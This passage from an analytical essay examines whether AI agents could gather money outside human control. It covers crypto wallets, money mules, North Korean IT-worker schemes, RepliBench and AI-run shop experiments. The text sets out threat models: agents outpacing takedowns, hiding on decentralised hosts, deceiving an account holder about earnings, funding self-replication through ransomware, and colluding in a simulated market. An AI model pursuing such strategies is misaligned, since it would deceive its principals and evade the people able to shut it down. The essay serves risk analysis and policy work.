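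That conclusion is out of date, or at least needs a new test, because Black and colleagues published in April 2025 and their best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR, a research group, measures the length of task that AI models can complete half the time. It put that model at about an hour in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026). Completing longer tasks doesn't necessarily mean a model can copy itself, but the older model's failure is weak evidence about the newer one. A wallet also removes part of the difficulty with identity checks, because a host that takes stablecoins may not ask for identification.

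Paying for servers still isn't enough to make an agent unstoppable. Qu and colleagues give the condition as

λ_spawn > λ_takedown,

which means that new copies must start faster than hosts and authorities shut old ones down. Suppose an agent has ten copies running and hosts close a fifth of them each day. It must start at least two a day to avoid shrinking, and more than two to grow. If starting a copy and running it for a day costs $30, ten copies need about $300 a day. A wallet lets the agent pay that bill, but it doesn't bring in the $300 or hide the copies from the people looking for them.

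An agent can therefore use a self-custody wallet in place of a bank account to receive money, hold it and pay anyone who takes crypto, with no verified person behind it. The wallet is a poor replacement when something goes wrong, because nobody will reverse a mistaken payment and an agent can't go to court over a frozen one. The companies the agent relies on are still identified, and a court can order Circle to freeze tokens or a hosting company to switch off a server without knowing who owns the agent, or whether anyone does.

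That works as long as there is a company to receive the order. Allen and colleagues leave open how anyone would detect and shut down an agent on decentralised infrastructure, where no single party has the authority or ability to intervene. Some networks already rent out many small owners' computers in exchange for crypto. An owner with one spare graphics processor may never learn what is running on it, and switching it off would stop only one copy of the agent.

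## Could accounts belonging to other people fill the gap?

An agent with a self-custody wallet can hold money without being linked to a verified person, but most ordinary suppliers and the largest cloud companies still want a card or a bank transfer. To buy from them, the agent needs to use somebody else's account. How far it could rely on that account depends on what the account holder knows and wants.

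### Four kinds of account holder

Imagine an AI system that earns $1,000 a week from logos, all of which goes into the bank account of a man called Martin. He could be any of these:

- *A willing partner.* Martin knows that an AI runs the business and is happy for it to continue, perhaps because he shares the profit.
- *Paid to lend his name.* Martin collects a fee for the use of his account and doesn't ask what it's for.
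- *Deceived.* Martin believes he is doing something else, such as handling payments for an employer who doesn't exist.
- *A victim of account takeover.* Somebody else, or the AI itself, has gained control of the account without his consent.

The bank treats Martin as the account holder in every case, so he can always ask it to block payments or close the account. But he has to notice a problem first and want to fix it.

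| Martin is | What he can notice | What he can undo |
|---|---|---|
| A willing partner | Every payment, if he reads his statements | He can cut off the AI's access and keep the balance |
| Paid to lend his name | Every payment, though he has a reason not to look | He can close the account, but may have to answer for what went through it |
| Deceived | The payments, but not their real purpose | He can stop once he learns the truth, though money he has passed on is hard to recover |
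| A victim of takeover | Strange payments, missing money or a login that no longer works | He can report it, and the bank can restore his access and may refund him |

If Martin was deceived but finds out and carries on for a fee, he moves to another row, because he is now lending his name. Banks often can't tell these two cases apart. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK regulator, reviewed how 13 firms handled suspect accounts. In *Firms’ use of the National Fraud Database (NFD)* (2025), it reports that firms found it hard to prove whether a customer had taken part willingly.

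A thief can also open a new account in a stolen name. The victim has never seen the account and receives no statements from it. In one American case described below, employers reported wages to the tax authorities in the names of identity theft victims, who might first have learned of their supposed jobs from the tax office.

Cifas, the non-profit that runs the UK's National Fraud Database, counts these kinds of case separately. For the first half of 2026, its *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026) reports nearly 130,000 cases of identity fraud, nearly 40,000 account takeovers, and more than 13,000 cases in which a genuine holder's account was linked to moving criminal money.

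### Money mules

Money mules move criminal money through their own accounts, some for a fee and others because they have been deceived. According to the FCA, 25 British firms removed 194,084 of them as customers between January 2022 and September 2023. Rolfe's *UK money mule surge highlights fraud as national security threat* gives a later FCA figure of more than 225,000 for 2024, up 23 percent in a year.

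Cifas's count is much lower because firms reported only 37 percent of the 194,084 mules to its National Fraud Database. One firm reported 6 percent of the mules it found. Cifas's count of mule cases rose 69 percent in a year, but some of the increase may come from better reporting. Cifas has introduced a new category for mules, which its members used for over 22,000 cases in 2025, according to the trade journalist Brian Sims.

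Because of the gaps in reporting, a bank can go on serving someone another bank has already caught. The FCA found that only one of the firms it reviewed checked existing customers against the database in real time. Another firm missed a warning about a customer for more than two years.

Few money mules go to prison. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Law Enforcement Takes Action Against More Than 3,000 Money Mules* describes a 2024 campaign in which US agencies sent about 2,970 warning letters and charged just over 20 people. Many recipients had started out as victims of romance or lottery scams. The European Banking Federation's *Paper trail ends in jail time for 1013 money mules* reports that a 2023 European police operation across 26 countries identified 10,759 mules and 474 recruiters and led to 1,013 arrests.

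How long the money stays in a mule's account matters more for accumulation. *Following the Fraud* (Westmore and Owen, 2025) examines £7.2 million that left the accounts of known mules at Lloyds Bank during eight weeks of 2024. Nearly 28 percent of the money that came in had gone within 15 minutes, and another 25 percent within the hour. Less than 15 percent was still there after a day. The data come from one bank, which also funded the research, but the pattern is strong enough that other banks probably see something similar.

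Criminals therefore use these accounts to pass money along, and keep it somewhere else. A human fraudster can withdraw the money as cash or send it to his own account. An AI system has no bank account of its own, so it would have to send the money to a crypto wallet or to yet another person's account.

About 60 percent of the mule accounts in the Lloyds data were more than a year old, and about 20 percent were over five. The bank had presumably checked these customers' identities when they joined, but those checks don't help much if somebody else starts using the account years later.

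### What North Korea paid for help

North Korea's remote IT workers are the closest human parallel to an AI that earns money under somebody else's name. The North Korean government sends skilled workers abroad to get remote jobs at foreign companies under false, stolen or borrowed identities, and uses their pay to fund its weapons programmes. The US government estimates that one worker can earn up to $300,000 a year, and that together they bring in hundreds of millions.

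North Korea's remote IT workers need people in the United States to help them. The Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes a scheme that ran from about 2021 to October 2024. Participants used the identities of at least 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 companies, making over $5 million for North Korea. Kejia Wang managed the American side and supervised at least five helpers, who kept hundreds of the employers' computers in their homes. He and one of those helpers, Zhenxing Wang, also set up shell companies whose bank accounts received millions of dollars from the scheme.

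The two Wangs and four other helpers received nearly $700,000 in total, about 14 percent of the $5 million. Help was much cheaper in an Arizona case. The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* reports that the scheme involved 68 stolen identities and defrauded 309 American businesses. Fortune (2025) reports that the woman, Chapman, charged $176,850 for her part, or about 1 percent of the $17 million.

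One broker could serve many workers. The Department of Justice says Oleksandr Didenko managed as many as 871 identities. Its press release *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme* says his customers got jobs at 40 US companies. In a group of five guilty pleas, the department describes other helpers who provided their own identities as well as false or stolen ones, so one operation can involve both lending a name and identity theft.

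The schemes lasted for years, and most of the money was gone by the time investigators reached the accounts. In June 2025 the FBI and a Pentagon investigative service announced that they had seized 29 accounts used to launder these workers' pay. The accounts held only tens of thousands of dollars. In a separate case from March 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) found that the vast majority of the payments went to the workers overseas.

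Prosecutors can reach the helpers much more easily than the workers. Kejia Wang got nine years in prison, Chapman eight and a half and Didenko five. HSToday's *DOJ Sentences 2 Men in North Korean Remote IT Worker Scheme* reports 18 months each for two men who had hosted laptops. Eight other people charged in the Wang case were still at large when the Wangs were sentenced. The Justice Department now has a programme aimed specifically at American helpers. If an AI system took the worker's place, the helper might be the only one a court could punish.

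### Why Martin might keep the money

North Korea paid its helpers mainly to get people hired and pass on the wages. An AI system that left its savings in Martin's account would have to trust him with a growing balance, and it couldn't sue him if he took it.

Suppose Martin gets a share *s* of the income each week, the rest stays in the account, and he expects the arrangement to last another year. He can look forward to 52 weekly fees. If he cares only about money, he does better by taking the balance once it is worth more than those fees, which happens after

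*w* = 52*s* / (1 − *s*)

weeks. The size of the income cancels out. At 14 percent, the rate in the Wang case, Martin is better off taking the money after about eight and a half weeks. At Chapman's 1 percent it takes about half a week, and even if he gets half of everything it takes only a year.

Real people have other motives, including loyalty and fear, and an AI that spent its income on new work would leave less for Martin to take. But the calculation suggests that storing money with someone costs much more than passing it through their account. Criminals can't sue their mules either, which may be one reason they move the money so quickly.

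### Where the comparison with an AI fails

The North Korean workers had to convince an employer that a particular American was doing the job. An AI that sells logos doesn't have to pretend to be anyone, because many customers only care about the logo. It therefore has less need for stolen identities than the workers did, and it doesn't need anyone to look after an employer's laptop.

Its account might also attract less attention. Banks find mules partly because victims complain and payments look suspicious. The FCA lists unexplained deposits and money that leaves within minutes among the signs that firms relied on. If Martin's account takes in ordinary payments for logos and pays ordinary bills, it is a small business account and looks like one. Mule figures are a poor guide to how often a bank would question an account like that. They also include only the people whom banks or police have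 caught.

Recruiting people could be cheaper for an AI. The European operation found about 23 mules for every recruiter, and one person can keep up only so many conversations. Software can run thousands at once. It would still need a real person or a real account each time, and every extra person is somebody who might talk. If each of 50 holders has a 2 percent chance of going to the bank or the police in a given month (an invented figure), the chance that none of them does is

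0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36.

So in almost two months out of three, at least one would report it. One report might expose only one account, but investigators can follow payments from that account to others.

### RepliBench and identity checks

An AI system without a person to lend it a name would have to pass identity checks by itself. The UK AI Security Institute tests this in RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. In the first RepliBench results, mentioned earlier, models struggled with identity checks, but those results are from April 2025 (Black and colleagues) and are now mostly of historical interest.

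The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives newer results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had success rates above 60 percent. The best models did well at getting money and computing power, but worse at copying themselves to new servers and staying there.

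RepliBench includes tasks on passing the identity checks that financial services require, but the 60 percent figure combines many different tasks, so it doesn't show how well models did on those checks. The tests also took place in controlled environments with simplified versions of the real tasks, so a real bank might not have opened an account for a model that succeeded. The UK AI Security Institute thought the models were unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions, and had seen no evidence of a model trying to do so spontaneously.

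These results cover models released up to October 2025, and newer ones may well do better. The Institute has since run tests with real internet access. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports 19 out-of-scope actions in 122 runs, but those were cybersecurity tests and didn't measure whether a model could open an account.

### What a cooperative owner changes

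Even if spend-only programs kept AI systems out of ordinary finance, an AI could gather money for itself through a cooperative owner's account, without stealing an account or tricking its holder. Martin, for example, can open a business account in his own name, pass the identity check truthfully and let the AI send the invoices and decide what to buy.

No payment program prevents this. Visa's and Mastercard's limits apply to purchases an agent makes with their tokens, not to how Martin's business gets paid. A bank can forbid him to share his password, but he could enter the payments himself. If he spends ten minutes each evening making whatever transfers the AI requests, the AI has the use of a bank account without logging in to it. With a Meow account, he wouldn't need to enter the transfers himself.

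This lets the AI receive, hold and reinvest money. But as with Dana's agent, it isn't autonomous accumulation, because Martin can end the arrangement whenever he likes.

To accumulate money in a bank account against the holder's wishes, an AI would plausibly need to deceive the holder or take over the account. Such accounts are also the most likely to close suddenly, because the holder has good reason to call the bank once he finds out. A willing partner's account is far more stable, but the AI can use it only while he agrees. The partner could deliberately give up control of the profits, for example by converting them to stablecoins and sending them to a wallet whose key only the AI has. The AI would then have money that the partner couldn't take back, without having needed a compromised account.

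Martin's agreement also depends on what he knows. If the AI keeps the books, it could tell him that the business made $400 this week when it made $1,000. He would then be deceived about the business he had agreed to take part in. The bank statement would show him the difference, provided it comes to him directly and he reads it.

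## Is it payment access or earning ability that limits accumulation?

Real agents have had more trouble earning money than Martin's imaginary AI, which made $1,000 a week, or Dana's hypothetical agent, which easily finds bakeries that need logos. An agent that costs more to run than it earns can't accumulate money, however easily it can open an account.

### When savings grow and when they level off

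A simple formula shows how earning and access fit together. Suppose an agent has *B* dollars at the start of a month. A month later it has

*B*′ = (1 − *s*) × [*B* × (1 + *g*) + *n*].

- *g* is the monthly return on money the agent already has, for instance from trading.
- *n* is what the agent earns from its work in a month, minus running costs such as model calls and servers.
- *s* is the share of the total that the owner withdraws at the end of the month.

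In an invented example, an agent starts with $1,000, makes 5 percent a month on its balance and earns another $500 a month after costs. If the owner takes nothing, the balance reaches about $25,500 after 24 months. If the owner takes 20 percent of the balance every month, it never exceeds $2,500, because at that level the agent adds $625 a month and the owner withdraws the same amount. After 24 months, this owner has taken out about $13,100.

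Five percent a month comes to about 80 percent a year, far more than most investors make. Even at that rate, growth speeds up only if (1 − *s*)(1 + *g*) is greater than 1, which here means the owner takes less than about 4.8 percent a month. If the owner takes 10 percent, the balance levels off near $8,200.

With a spend-only card program, *s* is effectively 100 percent, so the agent's own balance stays at zero. An account that can receive money allows a lower *s*.

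If *n* is negative, access to an account hardly helps an agent that starts with little. An agent that loses $500 a month, with the other figures unchanged, runs out of money in the third month even if its owner never withdraws any. To survive, it would have to start with more than $10,000, so that the 5 percent return covered the loss.

### Vending machines in simulation

Much of the evidence on *n* comes from Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by having them run businesses. Its founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, began with a simulation, *Vending-Bench* (2025), in which a language model runs one imaginary vending machine, ordering stock and paying regular fees.

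Results varied widely between runs of the same model. In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed the machine well. In its shortest run, it failed to stock the machine and searched for a support team that didn't exist. It then emailed imaginary executives about an imminent collapse and declared the business closed. When the simulation kept charging fees, the model sent an emergency email to complain.

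Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, but an average score would understate how much collapses like this matter for accumulation, because a single collapse can wipe out everything an agent has saved. If an agent had a 5 percent chance of collapse each month (an invented figure), it would have only a 29 percent chance of going 24 months without one.

The second version of the benchmark is harder. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a full simulated year with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the agent's final bank balance, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, and Epoch AI notes that even the top models get only a small fraction of that.

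In August 2026, Andon Labs published results from a competitive version, in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival vending machines on the same busy street and could email one another. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average final balance of $11,182, or at most about $930 a month. This result isn't directly comparable with the $63,000, because the three agents were competing for the same customers.

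A good score may also be weak evidence that a business needs a language model. *AutoVend* (2026) simulates a network of machines that share a warehouse, where every restocking visit costs money. Four of five language-model agents did worse than a simple rule-based stock-control program, which would cost an owner almost nothing to run.

### Shops with real customers

Anthropic and Andon Labs put an AI agent called Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. *Project Vend* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the shop lost money in its first phase, when Claudius ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. In the second phase, with newer models and better tools, the business expanded to New York and London. By December 2025, loss-making weeks had become rare.

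Newer models accounted for only part of the improvement. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, and its instructions required it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic considers these procedures among the most effective changes it made. A second agent, acting as chief executive, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80 percent after it started, but refunds tripled, and it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

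An agent that can easily collect income can still depend on people for everything it buys. Claudius, for example, could create payment links and collect money from customers, but it couldn't pay suppliers because Anthropic wanted it to check with a human before every purchase.

Other conditions were unusually favorable. The customers worked for the company that ran the experiment, and Andon Labs kept the shelves stocked. Anthropic's account doesn't include the cost of running the models. When Wall Street Journal reporters got their own installation, they talked the agent into giving away its whole inventory, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

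Sales from such machines were also small. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with total sales of just over $14,000. That is about $2,000 per machine, before subtracting the cost of the goods.

In April 2026, Andon Labs tried having an AI agent run a physical shop. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease in San Francisco at $7,500 a month. The agent, Luna, runs on Claude and received $100,000, a corporate credit card and two human employees to manage. Luna also handles the shop's banking, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), so it had far more access than Dana's agent has ever had.

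After five months, the budget had shrunk by roughly $8,000 a month to a little over $60,000. The shop had taken in about $20,000, which was about what the AI alone had cost Andon Labs in fees to Anthropic.

The real loss was probably bigger. If the revenue went back into the budget, total spending was about $60,000. Five months' rent would be $37,500, and the AI bill brings that to $57,500. The remaining $2,500 couldn't have covered both the stock and two people's wages in San Francisco, so Andon Labs must have paid some of the costs separately.

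Cheaper AI wouldn't have saved the shop either, because its revenue of $4,000 a month didn't cover the rent. Luna priced a history of the atomic bomb at $48, though it normally sells for $25. A reporter quoted by Slashdot visited on a sunny weekday afternoon and found nobody else in the shop. One clerk said he was almost running the store himself while an AI kept a checklist.

However, many new shops lose money in their first months, and Andon Labs set up Luna's shop to learn what AI can do rather than to maximise profit. Petersson also points to tests in which more ruthless models made more money. Luna, by contrast, was generous with days off and let 27 late arrivals pass without a warning.

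Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in April 2026, run by an agent called Mona on Google's Gemini. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in about a month the café made $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, including set-up costs and 3,000 rubber gloves. Mona forgot earlier orders once they no longer fit in the text the model can process at one time.

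Set-up costs can't explain the later results. In November, the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026). On many of those days, the cost of running the model matched or exceeded revenue, even before counting coffee, rent and baristas' wages.

Identity checks also made Mona's job harder. According to tportal's *Kafićem u Stockholmu upravlja AI*, the agent couldn't use BankID, the digital ID system that Swedish businesses rely on, so it chose suppliers that didn't ask for it. It chose its electricity supplier this way and signed a three-year contract without comparing prices. People had to register the business and deal with its taxes. An agent that can't prove who it represents may have to accept worse deals, which lowers *n*, so access and earning ability aren't fully separate.

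| Business | Who supplied the money and accounts | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Approved purchases, restocked shelves and got the agent out of bad deals | Few loss-making weeks by December 2025 |
| Luna's shop | Andon Labs: $100,000, a card and a lease | Ran the shop floor and stepped in over labour law | Budget down nearly 40 percent in five months |
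| Mona's café | Andon Labs: $21,000 | Made the coffee, registered the business and dealt with taxes | AI costs at or above revenue on many days in November 2026 |

### Work sold online

A shop may be an unfair test, since an agent that sells logos or computer code pays no rent and can't over-order stock. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) set out to measure how much remote work AI can automate, which is closer to the work a small agent might do. The paper appeared in October 2025, before Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it can't establish what current agents could earn. An agent that can do a job well enough must also get hired for it. On Taskmarket, where agents do get hired, total pay had reached only a few thousand dollars.

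The crypto payment protocol x402 gives a broader view because the blockchain records every sale. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) found about $52.7 million in payments from May 2025 to September 2026, spread over nearly 199 million transactions that averaged about 26 cents each.

Much of this wasn't ordinary trade. Hodge removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk payments from only one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. About $25.6 million remained, or roughly $1.6 million a month across all sellers.

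Working out how much of that came from AI agents is harder, because a simple script leaves the same record as an agent. Hodge used two tests. The looser one counts payers whose payments went through a facilitator, averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. The stricter one also requires that the pattern lasted for months and that the payer either joined a public register of agents or bought from more than one seller. Over the whole period, agents accounted for 7.5 percent of the remaining trade (about $1.9 million) on the looser test and 0.6 percent (about $150,000) on the stricter one.

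In 2026 the agents spent only about $5,000 to $11,000 a month, which fits the stricter estimate. The true figure could be higher, because both tests exclude an agent that keeps buying the same thing at the same price.

Hodge counted agents as buyers, and the sellers could be people, companies or other agents. Still, the figures imply a limit on how many agents could cover their costs by selling to each other. Even $11,000 a month would keep only 15 agents running on the dollar-an-hour model mentioned earlier. To earn more, an AI seller has to find human customers or sell to ordinary software.

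Other counts of x402 trade differ so much that any single total deserves suspicion. Artemis, a blockchain data company, looks for wash trading, in which the same party is secretly both buyer and seller. CryptoRank's *Analysts temper hype on x402, agentic AI commerce growth* reports that Artemis classified as artificial about 48 percent of transactions and 81 percent of the money in December 2025. Four Pillars, a crypto research firm, cites an Artemis average of 64 percent of transactions for the three months to early February 2026, and a one-day peak of 90 percent. Artemis keeps its exact method secret so that projects can't evade it, which also makes the figures hard to check.

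Estimates of monthly volume differ just as much. According to Blockport's *AI Agent Payments Far Smaller Than Reported; Rails Gain Momentum*, one figure for a recent 30-day period was $24 million, while the data firm Allium Labs measured about $3 million, or $1.6 million without wash trades. Noah Levine, who publicised the lowest figure, is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in crypto, so he had no obvious reason to make the market look small.

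### Can an agent live off trading?

An agent that trades doesn't need customers, and its profits count towards *g*. In autumn 2025 the research lab Nof1 ran Alpha Arena, a contest in which six language models each traded crypto with $10,000 of real money for just over two weeks. All six received the same prompts, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*.

Two models made money. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances:

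| Model | Final balance from $10,000 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 |
| Grok | $4,208 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 |

The six accounts together fell from $60,000 to about $42,300, a loss of nearly 30 percent. Protos puts GPT-5's loss at 63 percent, slightly more than ForkLog's balance implies. The contest's organiser, Jay Azhang, said in Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto* that language models don't handle series of numbers very well, and that his team had given them only numbers. He planned another round with better prompts and more statistical rigour.

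The next round, which ended in December 2025, went better. ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* reports that the winner made an average of 12 percent in two weeks and profited in all four of the round's competitions.

Luck could produce a result like that. If six traders had no skill, and their two-week returns averaged zero with a standard deviation of 10 percent, the best of the six would be up by nearly 13 percent on average. Making money in four competitions is better evidence than making it in one, but all four took place in the same two weeks, so one market movement could have helped in each. Neither round comes close to showing that an agent can make 5 percent a month for two years, and the models that took part are now about a year old.

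### What crime could pay for

An unsupervised AI might also make money illegally. The research group METR, then called ARC Evals, included this possibility in an early threat model. In July 2023, it described "autonomous replication and adaptation", in which AI agents acquire resources, copy themselves and deal with new problems. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) lists the model's first step as making money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime.

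METR's framework doesn't require an AI to be able to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. An agent might instead set up more agents that rent a commercial model. Those agents would have regular bills to pay, and the model's supplier could cut them off.

How much computing could crime buy? One estimate of criminal income comes from a model of human ransomware groups, which lock up a victim's data and demand payment. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) assumes a group of ten people who attempt 200 attacks a year. If 6.4 percent succeed and each success brings in an average of $165,000, the group receives

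200 × 0.064 × $165,000 ≈ $2.1 million

a year, or $210,000 per person before costs. About 20 percent of the money goes to whoever supplies the ransomware.

The remaining $1.7 million would pay to run about 190 copies of a dollar-an-hour model all year, if an AI were as good at the crime as the human group and had no other costs. Both assumptions are generous. The income figure is also a plausibility check within a theoretical model, not a measurement of what real groups earn.

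Limiting payment access would do little to stop an AI from collecting ransoms. Ransomware victims usually pay in crypto, so the AI would need only a wallet to receive the money. Spending it would be harder, because exchanges and stablecoin issuers watch for stolen funds, and police who might ignore a small logo business would investigate a string of attacks. But the attacks would harm victims long before the AI became rich. The same paper estimates that each successful attack causes about $800,000 in damage, nearly five times the average ransom.

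*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* also cites research on whether AI agents can steal from flawed blockchain programs. An AI that took over other people's computers could avoid paying for some of its computing, but *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that an AI doing so on its own initiative would face more barriers than one that people released deliberately.

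Since METR proposed its framework, people who work on AI safety have disagreed about how much the danger from AI depends on money. Some argue that an AI inside an AI developer may already have the resources it would otherwise need to buy, as ROME had Alibaba's processors. They consider earning money and renting servers a low bar, since many ordinary people could do both, and think an AI capable of expert research would be more dangerous inside the company than outside it.

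A developer can't switch off an outside agent's servers, because they belong to somebody else. Stopping the agent from buying computing power may be easier than stopping every crime it could commit. But hosting companies would still need to know what their customers are running, or at least notice when a customer behaves like an AI that nobody controls.

### When would access start to matter?

For an agent trying to support itself through honest work in 2026, earning ability seems to limit accumulation more than payment access does. Luna had a bank account, a credit card, staff and $100,000, and still lost money, which suggests that payment access alone is not enough. Claudius did better, but with a great deal of human help and friendly customers.

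The evidence is much weaker for agents that sell digital work. In one small counterexample, Andy couldn't access the money his agent had earned online. But one night's work doesn't show whether the agent could have covered its costs month after month.

Payment access could quickly replace earning ability as the main limit once an agent starts to make a profit. With *n* at −$500, the agent in the invented example goes broke whether or not it has its own account. With *n* at $500, an account is worth about $25,500 to it over two years if the owner withdraws nothing. A spend-only program leaves the agent with nothing in either case, but it prevents accumulation only in the second. So the fact that accounts add little for unprofitable agents doesn't show that they would add little for profitable ones.

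Better models won't necessarily make any particular agent profitable. Dana's customers and competitors can use the same models she does, and competition may push the price of a logo down towards the cost of making it.

Competition could also make access more important by narrowing margins. Suppose a logo takes $10 of computing and sells for $11. Dana's agent, with a verified owner and an ordinary account, makes $1 per logo. An equally skilled agent with no verified person behind it buys its computing through a reseller that charges 15 percent extra, so it spends $11.50 and loses 50 cents on every sale. With wider margins, it could absorb the extra cost. These prices are invented, but Mona's electricity contract shows how an agent might choose suppliers by whether they ask for identification. Crime is an exception, because a thief doesn't have to match an honest competitor's price.

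Agents with owners are also likely to get more access as they improve. In September 2026, Andon Labs announced Pion, a platform that lets people hand a business over to agents with tools for email, phone calls and banking. According to Slashdot, it is a research preview with a waiting list. People who join will presumably want their agents to have the access to customers and bank accounts that they need, and will have legal identities to offer.

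For a profitable agent of that kind, the owner's withdrawals become the main limit on savings. With the invented figures, withdrawing 20 percent a month keeps the balance below $2,500. If the owner withdraws only 4 percent, the balance reaches about $13,900 after 24 months and keeps growing without limit. An owner might well choose the lower rate, since there is an ordinary business reason to leave more money with an agent that makes a profit.

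## Should agents be given accounts that can receive money?

An owner decides how much of an agent's earnings to leave in its account. Lawmakers and payment companies decide whether the agent can have such an account. They could keep receiving accounts closed to agents, open them under an owner's supervision, or let AI systems own money themselves. Disagreement over these options is often about what agents would do if nobody offered them a supervised account.

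### Keep the proceeds with the principal

The most cautious policy is to give agents no account that can receive money, or to let an agent take payments only if the balance goes straight to its principal. Suppose Dana's agent can spend $200 a week and receives payments in a separate account, which her bank empties into Dana's own account every night. As with a fixed card mandate, the agent's budget doesn't grow with its sales, and Dana is still responsible for everything it takes in.

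The public arguments for this kind of caution are mostly about AI rights rather than bank accounts. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) names the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Harari, Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman and the physicist Max Tegmark as people who worry that rights for AI would outlaw an off-switch. An account that can receive money gives an agent no legal rights, but savings could make the agent harder to switch off in practice, because it could pay for a second server before anyone shut down the first.

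A ban would also burden people who do nothing wrong, and it would block only some of the ways agents can receive money. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), a law firm's notes on a discussion held that June, records a concern that rules that can reach only regulated financial firms would put the whole burden on those firms and leave technology companies and payment protocols unregulated. Under a ban, Visa and Meow would have to close their agents' accounts, but an agent could still create a crypto wallet from a random number.

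Supporters could reply that the nightly transfer barely inconveniences Dana, since the money is hers anyway. She would notice it mainly when the agent needed more than its allowance, for example $800 of paper for a $2,000 printing order. She would then have to look at the order and decide, which is the purpose of the rule. Supporters have a weaker answer about the channels that remain open. A rule for banks can't close them, so the policy depends on crypto remaining a poor substitute for a bank account.

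### Let agents earn under an owner's supervision

Catena, the start-up that has applied to open a trust bank, wants agents to have accounts that hold dollars and send and receive payments. Catena's *Our Banking and Governance Platform for AI Agents is Open* calls the principle "identity with accountability". The people who deploy an agent can halt it, cap its spending, restrict whom it deals with and audit every movement of money. Catena says these controls also work on some wallets it doesn't hold. The owner can see and stop the agent's income, which is an advantage over a wallet whose key only the agent has.

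Providers have a commercial interest in this answer. Catena has raised $48 million, including a $30 million round that Andreessen Horowitz's crypto fund co-led and Coinbase's investment arm joined. Its services for agents include earning a return on idle money. A company that wants agents to keep balances with it has little reason to recommend emptying their accounts every night, though the argument for supervision may still be right.

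Somebody also has to use the controls. Suppose Dana runs 25 agents and each makes 40 payments a day. If she spends five seconds on each payment, checking all 1,000 takes about 83 minutes a day, so she will probably turn on automatic approval. The bank's monitoring may not make up for the missing checks. Participants in Clifford Chance's roundtable said that fraud detection systems look for behaviour that differs from a human's, so they would flag ordinary payments by agents, and that nobody has a satisfactory solution yet.

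*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how AI systems could outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials without breaking any law. If AI systems used those resources more efficiently than people, the market would tend to move the resources to them. Even an attentive owner might see nothing wrong, because the account would exist to let the agent build up money, each purchase would be lawful and the owner would be making a profit. Returning the proceeds to the owner might not stop people from losing resources either, because a company that owned thousands of agents could outbid farmers for land with its own money.

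Providers could better address inattention by stopping an account's payments unless the owner checks the balance each month and confirms that the agent should continue. If Dana forgot about the agent, it would run for a few weeks at most. Providers could also cap the balance at, say, $2,000 and send anything above that to Dana. The agent would have working capital but couldn't compound its savings for long, which would address much of the concern behind the first policy.

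*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes the "A-corp", a new kind of company run by AIs. It would have a company's usual legal powers but, unlike Bayern's company without members, it would need identifiable human owners. Every action would carry a digital certificate linking it to the company and, through the company, to those owners. An AI manager could give other AIs narrower permissions under the same certificate.

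Arbel and colleagues want A-corps to hold assets partly because courts can take assets away. An AI needs computing power for almost any goal, so it would have a reason to avoid causing harm if the A-corp it runs could lose that computing power in a lawsuit. Arbel and colleagues list gradual disempowerment among the objections they answer. It is a natural objection, since an A-corp could keep growing while obeying every law.

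### Salib and Goldstein's argument for AI property

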